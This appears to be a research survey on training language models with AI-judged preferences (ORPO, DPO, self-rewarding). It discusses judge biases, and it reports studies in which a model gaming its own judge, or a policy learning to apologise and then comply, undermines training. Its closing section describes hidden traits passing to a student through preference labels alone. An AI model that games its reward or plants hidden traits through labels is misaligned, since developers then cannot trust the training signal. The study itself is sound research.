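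Imitation also clearly helped on the safety task. After SFT on the larger model's answers, OLMo answered safely on 99.8% of cybercrime prompts and 95.6% of prompts about violence. Further training with DPO cut these rates to 74.5% and 63.1%, while both stayed above 95% after ORPO. ORPO's imitation term probably helped by continuing to reward the larger model's refusals, but KTO also preserved the refusals without such a term. DPO did not cause this drop in safe answers on Llama.

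The safety results suggest that ORPO is good at keeping behaviour that the chosen answers demonstrate, but less good at extending it to kinds of request they don't cover. If that is right, developers who use ORPO for safety should focus more on covering many types of harmful request than on collecting more pairs of the same type.

Judges may also miss some effects of a domain change. Models trained on the engineering forum often explained cooking as a problem of heat and fat, and the standard judge still rated their answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to mark down answers in the wrong style, the SFT and DPO models trained only on engineering lost three to four points. They did not repeat this check for ORPO.

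### How varied are the answers?

Hong and colleagues found that an ORPO model's answers to the same prompt were more alike than a DPO model's, but its answers to different prompts were less alike. The average similarity between answers to different prompts was 0.52 for ORPO and 0.60 for DPO on Phi-2, and 0.51 and 0.57 on Llama-2. They infer that ORPO makes answers more specific to the instruction.

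Later studies found that ORPO's answers to the same prompt varied more than DPO's, the opposite of Hong and colleagues' result. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries per article and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 after SFT, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO. Janiak and colleagues found that ORPO was the only preference method that did not make answers to the same prompt less varied than the SFT model's. One possible reason for the conflict is that Hong and colleagues' DPO baseline was weak. On Phi-2, DPO had barely improved on SFT, so it may have changed the model too little to make its answers more uniform.

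The source of the chosen answers mattered more than the choice between ORPO and DPO. With synthetic pairs from the larger model, the score fell to 0.07–0.08 for all the offline methods, while PPO and GRPO stayed at 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of summaries from the DPO model trained on these pairs followed a template that began with "The article discusses". The larger model used this template equally often, but only 0.2% of human summaries did. The judge did not penalise the template, because each summary read well by itself.

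### Where ORPO is used in 2026

ORPO is now used mostly in research, either as one of several methods being compared or as a way to train small models with little compute. Larger projects that use direct alignment tend to choose DPO.

DPO also remains a common fallback when reinforcement learning proves difficult. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports that GRPO gave a Llama-based statistics model no stable gains and often damaged its general abilities while modestly improving its performance in statistics. Switching to DPO restored or improved general reasoning and kept the statistical knowledge. Online reinforcement learning is more attractive for tasks with checkable answers, or when varied output matters and the developer has the resources to sample and score new answers throughout training.

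ORPO therefore has a fairly narrow role, for developers who have a pretrained model, a single set of preference pairs whose chosen answers are good, and too little memory or time for a separate SFT stage. Someone who already has a fine-tuned model has little reason to use the full ORPO loss, and should compare the preference term alone with DPO, tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate for both.

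## What must be true of the AI judge for this training to work?

AI labels can be wrong fairly often and still train a good policy, as long as the mistakes don't follow a pattern. Recent judges agree with people on most pairs, but many favour an answer for its position, length or formatting, and extra labels can't correct these biases. ORPO also relies on the judge to choose the answers that the policy learns to imitate.

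Training on AI preferences rests on these assumptions:

- The judge is right more often than not on every kind of prompt.
- Its errors are scattered, not systematic.
- Its preferences are consistent enough for one score to represent them.
- It applies the written principles as their authors meant.
- The preference pairs cover the situations that matter.
- For ORPO, the chosen answer is worth imitating and not merely better than the other.

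### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose people would prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer 80% of the time, and 20% of labels flip at random. The Ramaphosa answer then wins in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ of the labels. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ turns a true preference $p$ into

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

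The better answer still ranks higher as long as the judge's error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Its lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so nearly four times as many labels are needed to establish the order with the same confidence. AI labels are cheap enough to collect that many. If the judge is wrong more than half the time, the order reverses, and collecting more labels increases confidence in the wrong order.

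Some evidence suggests that training averages out scattered errors. A reward model trained on labels from Lee and colleagues' smallest judge matched 66.4% of held-out human choices, compared with 62.7% for the labels themselves, even though the held-out pairs were probably harder.

Now suppose the judge favours long answers. The Ramaphosa answer leads by 1.39 on quality, but the Zuma answer rambles for a page, and the judge's length bias adds 2 points to its score. The Ramaphosa answer is now 0.61 behind and wins only 35% of comparisons. A thousand labels will give an estimate close to 35%, and a million will give a closer one, but neither will recover the 80% that quality alone would give. The policy therefore learns to ramble, however many labels are collected.

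### How often judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from April 2026. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that human experts had also judged, the judges agreed with the experts 79–85% of the time, excluding pairs the experts called ties. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38–0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement.

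Chance explains only part of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. If chance agreement is about a third, as they assume, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they exclude from the percentage but apparently include in kappa. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) counted ties, and five judges given a simple prompt agreed with people on only 58–66% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Ties matter for training because DPO and ORPO need a winner. If people see no difference and the judge names a winner anyway, its choice may rest on something irrelevant.

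Agreement also depends on the kind of prompt. Norman and colleagues ran the same judges on JudgeBench, 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct:

| Judge | Agrees with people (MT-Bench) | Picks the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
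| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The judges score almost the same on ordinary preferences (first column), so a developer who tested Llama 3.3 only on those would not learn that it picks the wrong answer a third of the time when there is a right one. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in some of the newer models, so those models might do better in normal use.

Every judge was right more than half the time on both tests, but this has to be true for each kind of prompt separately. A judge that is right on 90% of ordinary prompts and 30% of medical ones would score 84% on a test set with one medical prompt in ten, yet training on its labels would make the policy worse at medicine.

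This is most likely to happen with safety. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels. Developers had reported that such judges agreed closely with people on held-out data. But accuracy often fell close to chance when the answers came from different models, covered different types of harm or responded to prompts designed to get around safety training. The sample understates the judges' accuracy on typical data, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to judge. However, a dataset for safety training needs these difficult cases.

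### Position, length and formatting

Position bias varies widely between judges. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this, but Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one position about 62% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 69%. Repeating a question in the same order would not reveal Qwen's bias, because Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992.

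*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that judges can handle near-identical answers well and still be sensitive to position when the answers differ. GPT-4o showed no position bias on the near-identical pairs but a 15-point bias on real ones. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, with scores of 0.04 or less for all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie.

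Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight one in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in five languages, found that on average they favoured the first answer. When judging safety, they picked whichever answer came first in both orders 14.3% of the time, and whichever came second 1.9% of the time.

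Studies disagree on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict for any judge, and suggest that developers can worry less about length bias. Soumik found a bias in some judges by padding answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to 1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. Soumik's test is more convincing here because it changes the length while keeping the content nearly the same. *PRIMEAPE* also found that Llama 3.3 70B favours longer answers more than people do, by 9.9 points. Leaving out the three least accurate judges in that study raised the average length bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points, so choosing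 a more accurate judge doesn't necessarily help.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with Markdown headings, lists and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with scores of 0.40 to 0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for those four judges. The gap is large, though two people are too few for a precise comparison.

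An apology can also sway an AI judge of safety. In one example, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a model's answer to a request for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and added an apology and a refusal before the tweets without removing them. Across their dataset, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version of an otherwise identical answer by 97 points. The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, but adding apologies to one model's answers still raised its win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the eleven judges. A policy trained on such labels could learn to apologise and then comply. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently better at ignoring the apology.

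Judges can also favour their own writing, which matters most when the judge and the policy are related.

### Can one score represent the judge's preferences?

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. A reward model trained on the three comparisons minimises its loss by giving all three answers the same score, which loses the information in the labels. ORPO has no explicit scores but has the same limit, because A's odds can't be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's all at once. Its preference terms work against each other while its SFT term makes all three answers more likely.

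Such circles seem fairly rare with a good judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for a set of GPT-4o labels. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally became less consistent as the models it compared got closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent throughout. In the GPT-4o study, having the judge reason first made its pairwise verdicts more accurate but also produced more circles.

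The assumption that the judge's preferences never form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) is probably the least worrying for ordinary ORPO training. Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, which is too few to form a circle, and datasets like UltraFeedback derive their pairs from numerical scores, which always have a consistent order. The judge can still apply different standards to different prompts, for example by rewarding caution in one answer about medicine and penalising it in the next. For datasets that do contain circles, *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to find and remove the inconsistent comparisons before training.

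### Does the judge apply the principles as intended?

Different models can interpret the same principle in a written constitution differently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models infer principles from three sets of preferences and then apply them to individual pairs of answers. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from vague principles or noise rather than differences between models.

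A list of principles also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. One principle might favour GPT-4's answer about South Africa for its caution, and another might favour a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa" for its brevity. Clifford and colleagues compared a judge that read the whole list with a majority vote over the individual principles, and the two agreed on only 73% of pairs. Rewriting unclear principles raised agreement to 78%, but the judge's accuracy in predicting the original preferences rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

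Models inferred these principles, so there was no human author's intention for the judge to misread. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, offer a more direct test. They gave Llama-3.3-70B written definitions of several features of a prompt, such as whether it asks for an ordered procedure, and compared the model's answers with those of six human raters. On that feature, the model matched the raters on 139 of 182 prompts. On the other 43, it saw a request for steps where the raters saw none. Under the researchers' rules, refusing a request for steps on a sensitive topic is justified, so errors like these would push a policy towards refusing too much.

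### Do the pairs cover the situations that matter?

Training on accurate labels can still harm the policy if the dataset compares the wrong answers. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan points out that the derivation of DPO assumes a model that can change the probability of each answer independently. Real models can't, because all their answers depend on the same parameters. In Gopalan's toy model, which has one prompt, three answers and one adjustable parameter, DPO improves or harms the policy depending on which pairs the dataset contains.

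For example, suppose the best answer has medium length, the second best is long, and the worst is short and wrong. The policy starts by giving each a third of the probability, and it can change only how much it favours length. All the pairs compare the medium answer with the long one, and 80% of labels correctly pick the medium one. With $\beta = 1$, DPO learns odds of 4 to 1 for the medium answer over the long one. The policy can reach those odds only by favouring shorter answers in general, which also gives the short answer odds of 4 to 1 over the medium one. The probabilities become 76% for the short wrong answer, 19% for the best answer and 5% for the long one.

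A pair that included the short answer would have prevented this. ORPO's SFT term would also help, because it penalises any change that makes the chosen medium answer less likely. Large models are far more flexible than this, but they also generalise from the differences that the pairs happen to contain.

Preference data can cover a narrow range of behaviour. Of the 465 pairs in Lyu and Rahmani's dataset, 373 teach the policy to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal, 90 teach it to prefer a justified refusal to harmful compliance, and only two teach anything else. Gaps can also appear where labelling fails. In a separate test on 200 prompts, Llama produced no usable output for eight because it refused or offered support instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so although Llama succeeded on 96% of prompts overall, it failed on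 more than a third of those in one of the most sensitive categories.

### Is the chosen answer worth imitating?

A comparison shows only which of two answers is better, and both may be bad. If a model is asked who the president of South Africa is, and one answer names Jacob Zuma while the other names Thabo Mbeki, who left office in 2008, a judge can reasonably prefer the more recent president even though both answers are out of date. DPO trains the model only on this ranking, while ORPO also trains it to give the Zuma answer. Rejection sampling has the same weakness. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes this method, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the best one.

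The SFT term also makes wrong labels more costly. Take the earlier example, where the policy gives the Ramaphosa answer $P = 0.5$ and the Zuma answer $P = 0.4$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the judge marks the Zuma answer as chosen, then:

- The odds ratio is $0.67/1 = 0.67$, and $\delta = 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.6$.
- The push towards the Zuma answer has weight $1 + 0.1 \times 0.6/0.6 = 1.10$.
- The push away from the Ramaphosa answer has weight $0.1 \times 0.6/0.5 = 0.12$.

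With the correct label, the policy moved towards the Ramaphosa answer with weight 1.08 and away from the Zuma answer with weight 0.07. So the wrong label has a slightly stronger effect than the correct one.

The next table shows what happens if 20% of the labels on many pairs like this one are wrong. A positive number means that training makes the answer more likely. The DPO weights are for the start of training and are multiples of $\beta$, so only their signs can be compared with ORPO's.

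| Method | Answer | Correct label | Flipped label | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Ramaphosa | +1.08 | −0.12 | +0.84 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Zuma | −0.07 | +1.10 | +0.17 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 1$ | Ramaphosa | +1.80 | −1.20 | +1.20 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 1$ | Zuma | −0.67 | +2.00 | −0.13 |
| DPO | Ramaphosa | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| DPO | Zuma | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

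DPO has no separate imitation term, so a wrong label exactly cancels a right one at the start of training, and the net push on the Zuma answer stays negative until half the labels are wrong. ORPO also trains the policy to imitate every chosen answer, and right labels don't cancel the imitation of wrongly chosen ones. The net push on the Zuma answer turns positive once about 6% of labels are wrong at $\lambda = 0.1$, and once 25% are wrong at $\lambda = 1$. The Ramaphosa answer still gains more, so it stays ranked above the Zuma answer, but training reinforces the wrong answer too.

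This is arithmetic on the losses, not an experimental result, and the weights change during training. But it suggests that ORPO needs cleaner labels than DPO, especially at a low $\lambda$. If the judge scores each answer separately, as in UltraFeedback, the developer can discard pairs whose chosen answer scores below a minimum, which is a partial safeguard.

### What developers can do about bad labels

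Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order of the two responses is swapped would discard a modest share of the data. For the median judge in Norman and colleagues' study, swapping the order changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of the harder JudgeBench items.

Soumik tested a version that records a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 63.5% to 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other four judges' gains were smaller and statistically uncertain. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, swapping lowered every judge's score, by up to 11 points. Soumik therefore advises against swapping for such data. But LLMBar has no ties, so every recorded tie counts as a mistake. Someone building a training set can drop the tied pairs, and then the accuracy of the remaining labels is what matters.

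Swapping the order and also asking the judge to reason and score five criteria worked better. Agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude also had fewer ties than with swapping alone (12.5% against 32.8%), so less data would be wasted. However, Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, whereas reasoning alone reduced it to 0.49. Developers can avoid this preference more reliably by giving both answers the same formatting before the judge sees them.

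Dropping pairs the judge is uncertain about removes close calls, where labels are noisiest. This should help ORPO more than DPO, because ORPO also trains the model directly to imitate the preferred answer, even when the label is wrong. Filtering doesn't remove the judge's confident mistakes, such as a consistent preference for Markdown. It can also leave fewer examples of the difficult topics that a safety dataset most needs, so it helps to check which categories the discarded pairs come from.

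**Using several judges.** If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. The preference for Markdown in Soumik's study is an example of a shared mistake. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen panels agreed better with people and were less easily swayed by apologies and similar additions, but even the best panel remained sensitive to them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge's comparisons are instead of giving every judge an equal vote.

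Lyu and Rahmani ask the judge small factual questions about the prompt and each response, instead of asking for an overall verdict. Eight fixed rules turn the answers into verdicts such as "justified refusal", and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which response wins. If no rule applies or the verdicts tie, the pair gets no label. This removed 16 of 481 pairs.

The researchers also asked the same Llama model to judge the answers directly, with the rules described in its prompt. On the 443 pairs where both methods named a winner, they disagreed 93 times, or 21%. The researchers then used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B five times on each set of labels. The models trained on rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 45.6% for the models trained on direct verdicts. Both groups refused about 85% of toxic prompts.

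This is a real but limited improvement. The rule-based method itself selected the pairs, nobody checked which of the 93 reversed labels were right, and a simple text filter counted the refusals without assessing the other answers. The rules also inherit any errors in the answers to the small factual questions, including the tendency to detect requests for steps where there are none. Their main advantage is that a developer can trace a bad label to the question or rule that caused it, and correct every label it affected without calling the model again.

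A few human labels are most useful for measuring the judge's bias. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them. People then label 1,000 of those pairs and pick the longer answer in 55%, while the judge picked it in 70% of the same 1,000. The judge overstates the preference for length by about 15 points, and subtracting that from the 70% for the full set gives an estimate of 55%. Adding the 1,000 human labels to the judge's 100,000 would only lower the figure from 70% to 69.9%.

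This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues saw no gain from pooling human and AI labels, although they used different proportions. ORPO would need its own version of the DPO corrections in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, because correcting the preference term would not change which answers the SFT term imitates. The human sample also has to include enough examples from each important category. A thousand labels give a good estimate of the judge's average bias, but if only ten concern self-harm, that is too few to estimate its errors on that topic well.

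## What happens when the judge and the trained model are the same or related?

A model can improve by training on its own judgements, mainly because it becomes more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. The same process can reinforce its mistakes, and the gains tend to shrink after a few rounds. Judges tend to overrate models related to them, so the trained model can look better than it is.

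Circular feedback takes several forms, which often occur together:

- Self-judging: the policy, or a copy of it, labels its own answers.
- A related judge: the judge and the policy share an ancestor, or one has trained on the other's output.
- Repeated rounds: each model labels the data that trains its successor.
- Circular evaluation: the model that supplied the training labels also scores the finished policy.

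Circular evaluation doesn't change the policy, only what its developers believe about it. The other forms change what the policy learns.

### How can a model learn from its own judgements?

A model may improve by judging its own answers, even though the judge has no knowledge that the policy lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can hold knowledge it doesn't reliably use when it writes. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model that sometimes writes "Jacob Zuma" might still pick the Ramaphosa answer when shown both.

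Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any training that moves probability towards answers the model itself rates highly. In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If the new model then serves as judge and reference model for another round, the same thing happens again. Suppose a model can name only three presidents:

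| Rounds of sharpening | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Mbeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Here, sharpening takes the model from being right half the time to almost always, without teaching it any new facts. But sharpening helps only when the model's most likely answer is a good one. If the model had started with 50% on Zuma and 30% on Ramaphosa, it would have ended up naming Zuma, the wrong answer, 98.3% of the time.

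Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and kept the one to which the same model gave the highest probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step, which can miss the most likely answer as a whole. Training a model to imitate answers selected this way also improved its performance.

The other limit is coverage, the probability the model initially gives its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues measure how hard sharpening is by the average of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the favourite. If the favourite has a probability of 1%, this figure is 100, and the model needs about 100 samples on average to produce it once. The two samples in a preference pair would include it only about 2% of the time. Online methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can partly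 avoid this limit.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to repeated rounds with a DPO-style loss and proves that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper counts a model as failing when it gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that names Zuma 98.3% of the time is a success, whether or not that answer is correct. The theorem explains why the process can be stable, but not why it would make answers more accurate.

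A judge that compares two answers can do more than sharpen the policy. Its prompt might include a written principle or ask it to check each claim, which can bring in knowledge that the policy didn't use. This may be why Lee and colleagues saw gains even when the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 70B as its own judge. They first trained it with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model generated the grading examples, and they kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

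The resulting model, M1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, each time out of five points. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2, which labelled 6,942 pairs to train M3.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
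| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model improved at both answering and judging. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates don't correct for this. The researchers also blindly compared answers to 50 prompts themselves and found the same ranking. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved, which fits the idea that self-judging mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

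The experiment also relied on outside help. Human-ranked grading examples raised the judge's accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, compared with a gain of three points from self-training. The experiment also used another model, Claude 2, to determine when to stop each DPO run.

Yuan and colleagues found that training on self-judged preference pairs helped, but adding only the model's best answers as examples to imitate did not. At a low $\lambda$, ORPO is mostly imitation, which suggests that it may gain less than DPO from self-judged pairs. However, Huang and colleagues had success with imitation, so its effect may depend on the task.

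### Do the gains continue over more rounds?

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the procedure for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing shorter answers when scores were close. The researchers also tried training the judge. In this version, the model compared pairs of its own judgements, and DPO trained it on the ones it preferred. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

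| Round | Self-rewarding | Self-rewarding with judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth round. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, its score fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

Training the judge helped, but made its biases worse. When the model compared two judgements of the same answer, it preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

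This suggests that self-rewarding levels off partly because the policy's best and worst answers become more alike as it improves, which makes the labels less informative. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking rejected answers from an earlier model and chosen answers from a later one. The method beat standard self-rewarding in fewer rounds, but it needs self-rewarding to produce some improvement first. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses self-rewarding's weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

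Gains sometimes last longer. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter judge of text and images on pairs the judge had generated itself. Performance rose by about 10% in the first of four rounds and 3% in each later round.

Diversity can fall sharply even when accuracy doesn't. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) ran four rounds of training with identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. Between the second and fourth rounds, the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 to 5 in one setting, while accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.5%. In another, it fell from 95 to 7, and accuracy dropped from 36.6% to 27.6%. According to the paper, later rounds concentrated probability on a few outputs that had earned high rewards.

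*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues that DPO and GRPO both erode diversity, though in different ways, so self-judging is not the only cause of the loss. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies the collapse that can also result from rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. For ORPO, the risk probably depends on where the chosen answers come from. Its SFT term would reinforce a narrowing set of answers if they all came from the latest policy, but would counteract the narrowing if some came from people or other models.

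### When the judge changes along with the policy

Errors can also compound without any loss of diversity. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that both create images and judge whether an image matches its prompt. They trained the models using GRPO, with each model's own judgement as the reward and no preference pairs. In one version the judge was a frozen copy of the model, and in the other it shared the weights being trained.

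The model's own scores rose with both the frozen judge and the shared one, while outside measures of quality fell. Scores on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts, dropped by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal and varied, but details were wrong, such as a van where the prompt asked for a truck.

The shared judge also became worse at telling good images from bad ones. On a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts, its probability of scoring a good image above a bad one fell from 0.81 to 0.63. The frozen judge stayed at 0.81 on this set, but its correlation with three outside judges on the policy's latest images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. A frozen judge can therefore become unreliable as the policy's outputs move away from those the judge can assess well.

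Chen and Pan then tried updating the frozen judge with its own labels for new images. Each update restored some agreement with the outside judges, but less each time, and peak agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

Offline ORPO avoids part of this problem because the labels stay fixed during a training run. But if the trained policy then labels the next dataset, its judging ability may have changed too. This is an inference from image models and a different optimiser, but testing the judge on the same human-labelled pairs after every round is an easy way to check it.

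### Do judges favour themselves and their relatives?

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own answers and tend to prefer them. This *self-preference* isn't necessarily a mistake, because a strong model's answers may be better. Distinguishing bias from good judgement requires an outside standard, such as human verdicts or questions with known answers.

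Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether GPT-4 favours models such as Vicuna, which were trained on data from the GPT family. They used pairs of answers that people had already judged. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related models' answers more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points. Some of this gap could reflect a general preference, such as for longer answers, rather than the relationship between the models.

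Their main experiment separates these explanations better. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers used SFT, without preference pairs, to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

The leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is when its own teacher is the judge than its average across both students' teachers. If its win rate is 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other student's teacher, the average is 50% and the score is $(60-50)/50 = 20\%$. Li and colleagues average the scores of the two students. A better student should get a high win rate from both judges, so a difference in quality alone shouldn't produce a high score.

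For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not inevitable. The researchers then varied the relationship between the judges and the models that wrote the training data, using Mistral students from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
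| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, different generation | 2.8% |

When asked to identify their own students, the judges did about as well as random guessing or worse. Yet a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time. In a later version of the test, rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style reduced the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

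Training method also made a large difference. The score was 23.6% with SFT but only 5.2% with DPO. For DPO, the researchers first trained the student on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between pairs of responses. The large models therefore wrote the training answers in the SFT experiment but only labelled responses in the DPO experiment. This may explain the gap as much as the loss function does.

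Li and colleagues did not test ORPO, but its leakage could fall anywhere between their SFT and DPO results. If models related to the judge wrote the chosen answers, ORPO's SFT term would train the policy directly on their style. If the policy wrote both answers and the judge only picked one, leakage should be closer to the DPO result.

### Can hidden traits pass through preferences?

Related models can influence each other in ways that are invisible in the data. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea of *subliminal learning* in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained to imitate the numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The students were trained with SFT, without preference pairs. The 2026 paper argues that the effect comes from LoRA,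 an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* whether labels alone could carry a trait. An ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, told to love a particular animal. The sequence whose likelihood under the judge rose most with this instruction was labelled chosen, and the one whose likelihood rose least was labelled rejected.

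DPO on these pairs passed on the preferences for cats and lions, but barely passed on the one for pandas. To measure the effect, the researchers also trained a model with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. On 50 questions about favourite animals, the normally trained model gave the preferred animal a higher probability than the swapped model did 82% of the time for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas.

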